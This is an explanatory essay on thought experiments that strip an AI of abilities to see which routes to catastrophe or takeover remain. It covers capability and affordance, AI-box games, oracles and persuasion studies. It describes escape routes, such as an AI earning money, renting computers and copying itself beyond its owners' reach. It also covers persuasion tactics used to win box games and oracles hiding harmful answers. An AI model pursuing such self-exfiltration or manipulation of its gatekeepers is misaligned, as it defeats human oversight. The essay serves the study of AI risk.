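# Thought experiments that limit an AI's abilities to see which dangers remain

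## What the method is and which claim it tests

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often imagine an AI without a particular ability and ask what harm it could still do. This tests whether a danger depends on that ability. For example, if a burglar without a key could still get in through a back window or by knocking, the break-in doesn't depend on the key. If the burglar would have no other way in, the key matters a great deal, and the householder should find out who has copies.

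In the AI version, losing the key corresponds to a restriction, which is an assumption that limits the imagined AI, such as that it has no body. The method tests the claim that an advanced misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe or a takeover. In a takeover, AI systems gain power that people can no longer take back. Catastrophe is the broader term, because a disaster could kill a great many people and still leave the survivors able to switch the AI systems off.

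Many people who meet this claim suspect that it relies on a hidden premise. A program sits on a server, so to hurt people on a large scale it would seem to need some special power, perhaps an army of robots, hypnotic persuasiveness, or superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual task). Katja Grace, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, said in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014) that any takeover scenario has to explain how an "ethereal resident of a computer" comes to command physical resources.

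Specialists also disagree about how capable an AI must be before people can lose control of it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared published definitions of losing control over AI and found that some researchers tie the danger to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) requires even less capability, arguing that people can lose some degree of control to AI far below superintelligence.

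People can check whether a danger depends on a particular ability by imagining an AI that lacks it. If a doubter thinks the danger depends on robots, for example, they can imagine the AI without robots and look for another way it could cause the same harm.

The thought experiment assumes that the AI has a motive to do harm. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) reports that theories in criminology converge on the principle that harmful behaviour arises when motivation, capability and weak control come together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of control would similarly need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the AI access and opportunity. Thought experiments that limit an AI's abilities normally assume the harmful tendency and vary the rest. Holden Karnofsky does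 so openly in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), leaving the question of why any AI would attack for later essays. So a person can accept everything such a thought experiment shows and still expect no disaster, because they think developers will manage to build AI without harmful aims. A review in Lawfare likewise treats the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to have the aims its makers intend) and the chance that a misaligned AI would succeed as separate open questions.

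### Capability, affordance and disposition

A capability is something an AI is able to do, whether or not it would choose to. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a language model is an agent.

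An affordance is something in an AI's surroundings that lets it act, such as an internet connection, a bank account or a robot. The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the word for what things let a creature do, such as eat an apple or walk along a trail. A disposition is what a system tends to do in ordinary conditions, and AI researchers usually call it a "propensity".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) has a good example of the difference between capability and affordance. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court, without a racquet or ball, still knows how to serve but cannot do so now. Stix and colleagues make the same point about an AI that may write excellent e-mails but can't reach anyone until someone connects it to a mail system. Access alone is not enough either, since a chess program connected to a mail system still won't write to anyone.

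Capability and disposition are also distinct. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of an AI with high communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skill alone would suggest. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter mentions people's disposition to get angry when provoked, which nobody would ordinarily count as an ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose them. That message is evidence of a disposition to produce threats, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot could have carried any of them out.

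A loosely worded restriction can mean several different things. For example, "the AI cannot move objects" may mean that the AI lacks equipment, because nobody has connected a robot arm that it could use well. It may also mean that the AI lacks skill and would knock over a cup even with an arm attached. Connecting an arm would remove the first limit, but the AI would need better training to overcome the second. Some people will read the restriction more strictly, as forbidding anything that leads to an object moving, including asking a person to carry a box. That reading rules out most physical harm in advance and leaves little to investigate.

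Writers on AI disagree about what counts as a capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has, so an AI that loses its internet connection loses a capability. Harding and Sharadin count only the mathematical function at the core as the model, and treat content filters and connected tools as background conditions. Stix and colleagues define capabilities by what a system can do under ideal conditions and with sufficient resources, so an AI in a sealed room keeps all of its capabilities. That narrower sense suits restricted thought experiments better, because it lets a person remove the internet connection without changing the AI's skills.

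Stix and colleagues distinguish an affordance from the authorisation to use it. For example, an AI may have access to a company's payment system but be instructed not to use it. A misaligned AI may disregard that instruction unless a lock, a monitor or a person enforces it. "The AI is not allowed to spend money" is therefore a far weaker restriction than "the AI has no way to spend money", though people confuse the two in conversation.

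### The five parts

A route is a sequence of steps by which an AI with given capabilities and affordances could bring about a given harm. Every restricted thought experiment has five parts:

1. the restriction;
2. the AI's assumed aim;
3. the state of the world and its defences;
4. the harm that counts;
5. the search for a route.

Authors tend to state the restriction and leave much of the rest of the scenario unspecified. One commenter on Grace's request objected that, without a couple of pages on the available technology, the AI's energy and computing needs, and its motives, she was asking for "horror sci-fi short stories".

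A small example shows how much the unstated parts matter. Suppose an AI has no body but has an internet connection, and it aims to keep running after its owners decide to switch it off. Companies rent out computers to customers who can pay. The harm in question is a copy of the AI running where its owners cannot reach it. Someone looking for a route to this harm finds that the AI could earn money online, rent a computer and copy itself there.

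A tighter restriction cuts the connection, and every step of that route then fails. The AI can act only through the people who talk to it. Real deployments also differ in what the AI has access to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that an AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

Or leave the restriction alone and alter the aim. An AI whose only aim is to finish a calculation tonight gains nothing from a copy that runs next year, and it may never take the first step. An AI whose aim gives no weight to delay can wait until its owners grow careless. Another commenter on Grace's request imagined a takeover that lasts fifty, a hundred or five hundred years, since a machine need not value time as people do. These AIs could have identical capabilities. ("Aim" carries no theory of machine minds here. It describes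 what the AI's behaviour works towards.)

The result also depends heavily on the state of the world. If the companies that rent out computers check every customer's identity, the route in the example needs an extra step, which models could not reliably complete when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February 2026. A critic of Grace's request made a broader point with a parody set in 1920. An AI sells arithmetic over the telephone, outcompetes every human clerk, and ends up doing the accounts of every big company and taking over the world. The story works only because the AI has a tool from the future and everybody else has pencils. If the clerks had calculators, the AI would lose its advantage. Anyone who writes a modern scenario likewise has to decide which tools the defenders have, including AI systems of their own, and whether those systems stay on the defenders' side.

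The result also depends on which harm counts. In the example, the escaped copy has so far hurt nobody. A company's security team would call this a serious failure, while someone who counts only takeover would call the story unfinished. Stix and colleagues assessed 40 scenarios from the literature and distinguished three degrees of severity. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Most of the concretely described scenarios are in the bounded group.

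Sceptics and believers can be arguing about different claims. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers extinction specifically, and the article concludes that it "wouldn't be that easy". Both could be right about the same AI, since one that can defeat humanity might not be able to kill everyone.

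The search for routes is easy to overlook because whoever tells the story does it in their head. Grace quoted a well-known route from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that ran through biology to molecular machines. A reader who knew only that route might conclude that an AI without advanced biology is harmless. When Grace asked what else such an AI could try, readers sent in routes of several other kinds. The list grew because more people had looked, while the imagined AI's abilities stayed the same.

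### Forecasts, worst cases and building plans

A scenario that restricts an AI's abilities makes a conditional claim about what the AI could do under the stated assumptions. It doesn't predict that real systems will have the same restrictions. For example, a scenario about an AI without internet access would not be refuted if most AIs turned out to be connected. A forecast, by contrast, can be checked against events because it states what its author expects to happen. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, presents a "best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI. Its authors' *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimates that reality was moving at about 70 to 90% of the pace they had predicted.

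The difference matters because detailed stories are improbable. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of going as written given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, accept this about the scenario in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that it "isn't a prediction" and that any particular path soon becomes very unlikely. They add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it when many paths lead to the same place. This is true of a chess match between a grandmaster and a beginner, but a single story cannot establish that it is true of takeover. That would require either many independent routes to takeover or a general reason why closing one leaves others open.

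The method takes away an AI's advantages to test whether the danger depends on them. A worst-case story instead gives the AI every advantage, which makes sense for an engineer who wants to know whether a safeguard would hold against the strongest possible opponent. But if an AI with godlike powers wins, readers can't tell whether it needed those powers.

The method differs from proposals to build a limited AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions work on separating predictive ability from agency, to produce AI that predicts but does not act on its own, and Stix and colleagues advise giving each AI only the affordances its task requires. Under such proposals, somebody has to keep the limit in place, possibly for years and against commercial pressure to relax it. In a thought experiment, the author stipulates the limit. The results still bear on these proposals, because if an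 imagined AI without some affordance can do the harm anyway, removing that affordance from a real one provides less safety than its builders may hope.

The best-known examples date from 2002 to 2025. In 2002 Yudkowsky played an AI that could only exchange typed messages with a human gatekeeper and had to persuade the gatekeeper to release it. Grace posted her request for takeover mechanisms in 2014. In 2022 Karnofsky argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, tells the story of an invented AI called Sable. They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that Sable takes one of many routes open to it.

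## What such a thought experiment can and cannot prove

In a thought experiment that restricts an AI's abilities, finding a route to catastrophe proves much more than finding none. For example, one workable route for an AI without a body refutes the claim that an AI needs a body to cause a catastrophe. If the search turns up nothing, the claim may be true, or the searcher may have missed a route.

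One workable example is enough to prove that an AI could do something without a body. Proving that no AI could do it means ruling out every route, including those that nobody has thought of. That is possible when there are few enough cases to check. A computer can run through all the positions in noughts and crosses, for example, and show that a careful player never has to lose. But nobody can list every sequence of steps open to an AI in a world of eight billion people.

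The route has to be sound, though. The AI must be able to take each step with the abilities it has left, the steps must work against the assumed defences, and together they must produce the harm. If an AI that supposedly cannot persuade anyone "gets the engineers on its side", the author has given the ability back without saying so. Many published scenarios have too little detail to check this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that people who discuss sudden loss of control tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios. Its own model of such a case, taken from a fictional story, goes from a superintelligent AI to biological weapons and drones, and then to extinction. The model identifies the kind of harm but is too brief to show which of the AI's abilities the story requires.

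### What philosophers say about imagined cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) treats how we can learn about the real world just by thinking as the subject's central question. One answer is that a thought experiment can show that something is possible when a statement says it is impossible. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this kind of thought experiment a "necessity refuter". A scenario that limits an AI's abilities but still shows a route to harm works this way.

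Rachel Cooper, another philosopher, also covers the negative result. In her account, a thought experimenter adjusts her picture of the world to fit a "what if" question. If she ends up with a consistent model, the scenario is possible, and if no consistent model can exist, it is impossible. Proving impossibility therefore requires a contradiction, and failing to think of a route to harm is not enough. Proving possibility also shows less than a worried reader might think, because a consistent scenario can still be hopeless in practice. For example, there is no contradiction in an AI guessing a bank's password on its first attempt, but the chance of that is tiny.

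The Roman poet Lucretius shows how a negative conclusion can go wrong. He imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there is no edge there, and if it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. He concluded that space is infinite. But space could be finite and have no edge, just as a circle has a finite length and no end. Lucretius reasoned well about the possibilities he knew of, but he missed this one. Someone who decides that a bodiless AI is harmless because it could neither hire helpers nor break into computers risks the same mistake, since the AI might do harm in a way they haven't thought of.

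Philosophers disagree about where the knowledge gained from a thought experiment comes from. John Norton holds that every thought experiment is an argument, perhaps a disguised one, with premises grounded in experience. The picturesque details may help people follow the argument, but it would work without them. James Robert Brown argues in *Do Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism?* that some thought experiments give insight into nature without relying on observation. A favourite example is Galileo's thought experiment about falling objects. If heavy things fall faster than light ones, a cannonball tied to a musket ball should fall faster than the cannonball alone, because the pair is heavier. But it should also fall more slowly, because the musket ball holds it back. The contradiction disappears only if everything falls at the same speed, and Galileo seems to have reached that conclusion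 without a physical experiment.

Critics of Norton reply that people can rewrite any laboratory experiment as an argument too, yet nobody concludes that laboratories are unnecessary. The dispute matters little for AI scenarios. Brown claims this special insight only for a few cases, and a takeover story is unlikely to be one of them, because it depends on ordinary facts, such as how many people will work for an employer they have never met and how quickly banks notice fraud. Norton's advice to write the scenario out as premises and a conclusion, and then argue about the premises, is therefore useful here even if his theory is wrong.

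Critics can also respond with what the encyclopedia calls "counter thought experiments", in which they keep the same set-up but argue that something else would happen. In an AI scenario, a critic might add a bank clerk who becomes suspicious and calls the police. The route fails if such a call is likely and the AI has no answer to it. A call that is merely possible makes the harm less likely, but the AI could still succeed.

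### Arguing from unfavourable assumptions

When people dispute an author's premises, the author can try arguing from the other side's premises. RAND analysts did this for the United States Air Force in the 1950s. They called it an a fortiori argument, meaning that a conclusion reached under unfavourable assumptions holds all the more under favourable ones.

*Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) works through a numerical example. An air force has $60 million to add to its defences, and the analyst wants to spend all of it on shelters at the airfields. Rival proposals would spend it on local defences, on defences that cover a wide area, or on a mix of the two. The analyst estimates that 24% of the force would survive a large attack with shelters, and at most 9% with any of the other plans. Against a small attack, area defence does slightly better than shelters, with 68% of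 the force surviving compared with 66%.

The rivals object that the analyst has underrated their equipment and overrated the shelters. Kahn and Mann recalculate with each rival's preferred equipment 10% more effective and the shelters 10% less effective. The supporter of local defences now loses the comparison at every size of attack, even on assumptions of their own choosing. Area defence now leads 70% to 65% against a small attack but still does far worse against a large one. Its supporter can defend it only by assuming that a large attack will never come.

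Kahn and Mann concluded that people who disagree about performance often think they must also disagree about a recommendation, when the recommendation would be the same under either view. They advised analysts to "bend over backwards to hurt our system" and see whether it still wins. If it doesn't, they recommended a break-even analysis, in which the analyst finds the assumptions that make the options equal and asks the audience whether those assumptions are reasonable.

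The technique can also settle part of a question and leave the rest open. In Quade and Boucher's *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (1968), a RAND collection, Albert Madansky compares three weapon systems by the targets each would destroy for a given cost in two possible futures. The first system scores 96 and 36, the second 87 and 22, and the third 72 and 72. The first beats the second in both futures, so there is no reason to buy the second. But choosing between the first and the third requires a view about which future is coming.

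An author who wants to show that AI is dangerous can use the same approach by assuming that the AI lacks the abilities skeptics doubt it will have. If the harm still follows when the AI has only ordinary powers of persuasion, doubts about superhuman persuasion are no longer an objection. If the harm doesn't follow, the author can ask how persuasive the AI would have to be to cause it. Readers can judge an answer such as "about as persuasive as a competent telephone salesperson" for themselves.

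The handicap must apply to the assumptions in dispute. An author who denies the AI a body but assumes that nobody checks identities or watches bank accounts has limited the AI in one way while making its task easier in others.

The inference that a strong AI could do whatever a weak one could also holds only if everything else stays the same. In that case, an AI that regains a skill can leave it unused, so every route it had before is still open. But other things usually change along with an AI's skills. If AI systems become better at breaking into computers, the defenders' systems probably become better at finding the weaknesses, and people may watch a powerful AI more closely than a weak one. A strong AI could then fail where a weak one, facing poorer defenses and less scrutiny, would have succeeded.

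Worst-case stories, by contrast, can make people too pessimistic about defences. Madansky repeats a colleague's warning that planners who test every option against the enemy's best strategy may reject them all and buy nothing, even though some would have worked in other reasonable contingencies. Likewise, a safeguard that fails against an imagined AI with unlimited powers may still stop most of the AIs that people build.

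### Three routes and what closes them

A small example shows how to tell which abilities matter. Suppose exactly three routes lead to some catastrophe and each needs two abilities. The letters are only for illustration, and real routes would need more abilities.

- Route A needs hacking and money.
- Route B needs persuasion and strategy.
- Route C needs technology research and persuasion.

(All five abilities resemble entries in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of six AI "superpowers".)

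An AI that loses persuasion can't take route B or C, but it can still take A. So persuasion is not necessary for the catastrophe, even though two of the three routes use it. None of the other four abilities is necessary either. For instance, an AI without hacking can still take B or C, and an AI without strategy can still take A or C. But an AI with only one of the five abilities can't take any of the routes.

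Closing all three routes therefore takes a combination. To close A, the AI must lose either hacking or money. To close B and C, it must lose either persuasion, which both of them need, or strategy and technology research together. Putting these choices together gives four sets:

- {persuasion, hacking}
- {persuasion, money}
- {strategy, technology, hacking}
- {strategy, technology, money}

No set contains anything superfluous, since giving back any one ability reopens at least one route.

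Suppose there is also a route D, which needs strategy and money. An AI without persuasion and hacking could take it, so removing the first set of abilities no longer closes every route. But route A still works, so an AI without persuasion can still cause the catastrophe. Finding a new route can show that removing certain abilities wouldn't be enough to stop an AI, but it can't invalidate a sound route found earlier.

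Nobody has a complete list of this kind for the real world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a nation that hopes to use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. It leaves open whether cyberattacks would suffice and whether extreme persuasiveness could replace physical force. If researchers cannot yet say whether one ability is enough, they are far from knowing which combinations of limits would close every route.

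### Abilities that an AI can get back

So far the example has assumed that an AI can't regain an ability once it is removed. But an AI with money could pay a public relations firm to do its persuading. If hired persuasion is good enough, removing the AI's own ability to persuade leaves Routes B and C open and adds one step to each.

The AI may also be able to steal money by hacking. If so, an AI that starts with neither money nor persuasion can get both, because it can use the stolen money to buy persuasion. The table shows what happens to the four sets under these assumptions, with the original three routes.

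| Abilities removed | Nothing can be regained | Money buys persuasion | Money buys persuasion, and hacking brings in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, hacking | All closed | B and C open | B and C open |
| Persuasion, money | All closed | All closed | A, B and C open |
| Strategy, technology, hacking | All closed | All closed | All closed |
| Strategy, technology, money | All closed | All closed | A open |

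Only one of the four sets still works in the last column, and it would fail too if the AI could use its money to hire hackers. A restriction works only if the AI cannot use what it has left to regain the missing ability. Before looking for routes, anyone running such a thought experiment should therefore list what the AI keeps, add whatever it could obtain with that, and repeat until there is nothing new to add.

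If an AI can earn money only by persuading customers, and can get persuasion only by paying for it, then it can't regain either once it has lost both. Purchases also have drawbacks that the table leaves out. A hired firm may do the job badly, ask awkward questions or keep records, so a substitute can keep a route open but make it slower and easier to detect.

Kahn and Mann warned military planners about a similar mistake. They noted that plugging one hole may force the enemy to another that is just as disastrous, and complained that too many studies were designed against a particular tactic instead of against the enemy. They thought the reason was partly psychological, because neither side bothers with subtle tactics while a defence has obvious holes, so planners find it hard to take those tactics seriously in time. A search that stops once the obvious routes are closed can likewise miss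 the subtle ones.

### Why many routes do not simply add up

If several routes could each lead to disaster, blocking one of them is not enough. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, makes this point against critics who see a takeover as a chain of events that must all happen. The essay describes four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage:

- Somebody could discover how to build general AI when powerful computers are already plentiful, so that thousands or millions of copies could run at once.
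- AIs could design faster and faster hardware for themselves.
- AIs could design smarter and smarter successors.
- People could hand over work little by little until AIs run large parts of society.

How much having many routes raises the chance of disaster depends on how the routes are related. Suppose each of three routes has a 10% chance of being open. If they are independent, the chance that all three are closed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, which leaves a 27.1% chance that at least one is open. But if all three depend only on whether the AI can hide what it is doing, they are either all open or all closed, and the chance that at least one is open is 10%, the same as for a single route. Adding the three figures gives 30%, which would be correct only if no two routes could be open at once.

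Most real cases fall between these. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a disaster may happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. Routes A, B and C have a mixed structure too. If the AI's skill at persuasion determines whether B and C are both open or both closed, and A is independent of them, the chance that at least one route is open is 19%.

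A shared obstacle also caps the chance that at least one route works. Suppose every route requires the AI to stay undetected for a year, which has a 20% chance, and each route then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route has a 10% chance overall, and the chance that at least one of three works is 17.5%. With ten routes it is just under 20%, and adding more cannot raise it above 20%. If ten routes were fully independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works would be about 65%.

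The number of routes in a scenario is less informative than what they have in common. Someone who doubts that AIs could rapidly improve their own hardware and software can reject two of Sotala's four routes at once. The scenarios in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) all include a stage at which the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, so anything that reliably prevented this would block all of them. But it might not prevent every catastrophe. In a book chapter on the same theme, Sotala considers different levels of strategic advantage and dangerous capabilities that could appear well before superintelligence.

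Several routes can also depend on the same uncertain assumption. If an author has overestimated how willing people are to work for an anonymous employer, every route that relies on paid helpers is less likely than it seemed, even if the routes have nothing else in common.

An ability can be unnecessary and still increase the danger. Suppose again that each of the three routes has a 10% chance of being open, and that the AI cannot buy persuasion. If the routes are independent, removing persuasion closes B and C and reduces the chance that at least one route is open from 27.1% to 10%. This eliminates most of the danger, even though persuasion was never necessary. If all three routes depend on the same obstacle, the chance is 10% with or without persuasion, so removing it makes no difference.

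## An AI that can only talk, only answer, or say nothing

To explore whether the danger comes from an AI's access to the outside world, we can imagine removing that access in stages. At first the AI is allowed to talk freely with one person, then only to answer questions, and finally it can't send anything out. Writers on AI call this isolation "boxing". Each stage closes some routes to harm but also makes the AI less useful to its owners.

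### Talking to one person: the AI-box game

In early proposals for boxing, developers would keep an advanced AI on sealed hardware and communicate with it through a single text channel until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky objected that an AI that thinks faster and better than people would talk somebody into releasing it. His opponents answered that they could always say no. In 2002 he tested this with a game in which he played the AI and a doubter played the gatekeeper. The disputed claim was that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", where a transhuman is a mind beyond the human level.

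The players typed messages to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If Yudkowsky failed to get out, he would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Only the minimum time and secrecy were settled beforehand. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards, and said that he had kept to the AI's part of them in both games:

- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
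- The AI player may lie and manipulate, and may promise anything within the story, but may not offer bribes or make threats in the real world.
- Only a knowing, voluntary release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not, and neither does getting them to accept a dangerous blueprint.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without a committee or advice from real friends.
- Neither player reveals what they wrote unless both agree.

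Yudkowsky won both games. Nathan Russell released him in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the second game took about four hours, because the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. People later offered him stakes of thousands of dollars, and he played three more games. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, saying he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

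Other people's results are also mixed. Many players report their games on the web forum LessWrong. According to its page *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times with no time limit and won often but not always. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage described one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. Counting an earlier loss and three later games, Tuxedage won two of five games as the AI. The player in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who acted like a slow bureaucracy and always needed to check with somebody else.

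Most players keep their conversations secret, but *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes one in which the AI won, partly reconstructed from memory. The gatekeeper had put the AI's chance of winning at 0%. The AI player mainly argued that confining a thinking being is cruel, adding that isolation might damage its mind and that its keepers might already have restarted it many times without its knowledge. The gatekeeper let the AI out after two hours and 32 minutes. A friend who reviewed the game accepted the win, but worried that the agreed backstory, in which competent engineers had built the AI, had made the gatekeeper too trusting.

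### What the game shows

If the reports are honest, they show that text alone can persuade someone who had resolved to refuse. Gatekeepers' confidence was also a poor guide. One of Tuxedage's opponents gave the AI a 2% chance of winning, and although he won, he came close to losing several times. He concluded that being unable to think of a convincing argument is weak evidence that none exists.

The games can't show how often an AI would succeed, because players choose to take part and a gatekeeper who wins easily has little to write about. Suppose AI players win 5 games in every 100 and report all of them, while gatekeepers report a tenth of their 95 wins. The AI would then appear to win about a third of the time. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a confident gatekeeper who gave in to a housemate after about four hours. One commenter on it admitted to having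 won as gatekeeper and never reported it.

Keeping the logs secret makes the wins harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he expected readers to say they would never have fallen for that argument, even though a different one might have worked on them. But outsiders can't rule out that the gatekeeper gave in to publicise the dangers of AI. Other players read the logs of some of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that nobody had broken the rules, which helps a little. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

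A superintelligence would probably be more skilled than the human who plays the AI in the game. But the game's results don't by themselves show that a real AI would succeed more often, because the game differs from reality in other ways, some favouring the real AI and some the real gatekeeper. The gatekeeper in the game knows that typing the words will release nothing, whereas a real one might believe that billions of lives were at stake. A commenter pointed out that prisoners try to talk their way past guards all the time and almost never succeed. On the other hand, a real gatekeeper might have to hold out for years instead of two hours.

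The rule against tricks also leaves out some of the danger. The player who lost to the bureaucratic gatekeeper had already gained access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had gotten tiny robots released into the atmosphere. The game still counted as a loss for the player, though the same concessions could have been disastrous in reality. In another game, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage no longer stood by the decision on reflection, but a real release might be impossible to undo.

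### Answering questions

An AI that acts on the world only by answering questions is called an "oracle". In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The most obvious problem is that people read its answers, so it could hide persuasion in them.

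An answer can also do harm without changing anyone's mind about the AI. Suppose a hospital asks for a new drug, and the oracle supplies one that passes every test but causes an illness ten years later. Doctors would harm their patients by prescribing it in good faith. The danger depends on how easily people can check the answer. If someone asks for two numbers that multiply to give a third, a calculator can confirm the answer at once, but a plan for reforming an economy is much harder to check.

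A different problem is that even a true prediction can do harm. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, a company builds a machine that makes predictions about almost anything. The characters come to worry that, because people act on its predictions, the machine could end up making self-fulfilling ones.

For example, suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 2%, customers leave their money in the bank, and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If the forecast is 99%, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the chance of failure rises to 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate once published, so asking the oracle to be accurate doesn't determine which one it gives.

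A common scoring method even gives a better score to the harmful forecast. The penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. When the forecast equals the true probability *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0196 for the 2% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% one. The forecast that ruins the bank gets about half the penalty because its outcome is closer to certain.

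Whether an oracle would learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts depends on its training. If developers train it on old records, its forecasts can't have affected the outcomes, so it gains nothing from self-fulfilling ones. The risk appears when developers put several versions into use and keep whichever scores best, since the highest scorer could be one whose forecasts happen to cause bank runs. Many training methods don't compare versions this way. They adjust the system towards what actually happened, regardless of what would have happened after a different forecast. Demski's characters disagree about how much protection this gives.

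Armstrong later proposed scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. On one day in ten, say, the forecast would go into a sealed file until the outcome was known. An unread forecast can't start a bank run, so the oracle would gain nothing from self-fulfilling predictions. But the forecasts people do read would describe what would happen if nobody had read them. They could be wrong whenever readers react, and a published one could still start a run by accident.

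A stricter oracle could only choose among answers that people had written in advance. Choosing one of four options conveys two bits of information, which is too little to make an emotional plea for release. But a wrong choice could still be disastrous if the question was whether a new reactor is safe to switch on.

### Sending nothing out

The last step is an AI that sends nothing to people or other machines. It can't persuade anyone, supply a faulty design or publish a forecast, so it can't use any of the routes described so far.

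A real computer always affects its surroundings, since it gives off heat and radio noise and draws a varying amount of power. Whether an AI could use any of these effects to reach the outside is partly an engineering question. LessWrong also lists discovering unknown physics among the more speculative means of escape. An author can rule all of this out by stipulating that the AI affects nothing outside its box, but that makes the AI harmless by definition.

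People could still open the box. A sealed AI costs money to run and gives its owners nothing in return, so they would always have a reason to look at what it had worked out. Once somebody reads a result, the AI is in effect an oracle, and the same is true if researchers examine its internal workings and act on what they find. A misaligned AI might prepare for this by leaving results that would mislead whoever read them.

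### The price of isolation

The table sets out what people could use the AI for at each stage, and what could still go wrong.

| What the AI may send out | What people could use it for | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation with one person | Almost any work that consists of advice or writing | Persuasion, faulty designs, self-fulfilling predictions |
| Written answers to questions | Research, designs and forecasts | The same, with less chance to build up a relationship |
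| A choice among fixed answers | Checking and sorting | A wrong answer that people trust |
| Nothing | Nothing, until somebody looks | Overlooked physical effects, or a decision to open the box |

A commenter on *The Hardcore AI Box Experiment* wrote that physically boxing an AI is easy and that the hard part is getting useful information out of it safely. They later retracted the remark.

How much usefulness an AI loses through isolation depends on its task. A system that forecasts the weather loses nothing if its owners cut off its e-mail, because forecasting doesn't require e-mail. An AI that proposes mathematical proofs can be useful with a very narrow channel if a simple program checks each proof and people see only whether it passed. Isolation reduces usefulness most when the work requires long explanations that people can't check, such as advice on running a company.

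Developers have mostly chosen usefulness over confinement. The gatekeeper who lost to a housemate pointed out that OpenAI and Google gave their AIs internet access within months of launching them. A commenter replied that staff still act as something like gatekeepers, because they read a model's output before deciding whether the model is fit for release. Those employees may also overestimate their ability to resist being misled.

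### What experiments on persuasion have measured

Researchers have measured how well real AI systems persuade people, in trials far larger than the box games. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models that was trying to change their view, and then rated their agreement again.

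The typical conversation moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, instructions and training could reach 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversation also moved people more than a written message did, by 41% for one model and 52% for another.

The models did not seem to rely on finding each person's weaknesses, since giving them personal information about the participant added less than one point. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked best, and they were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been a by-product of producing so many claims.

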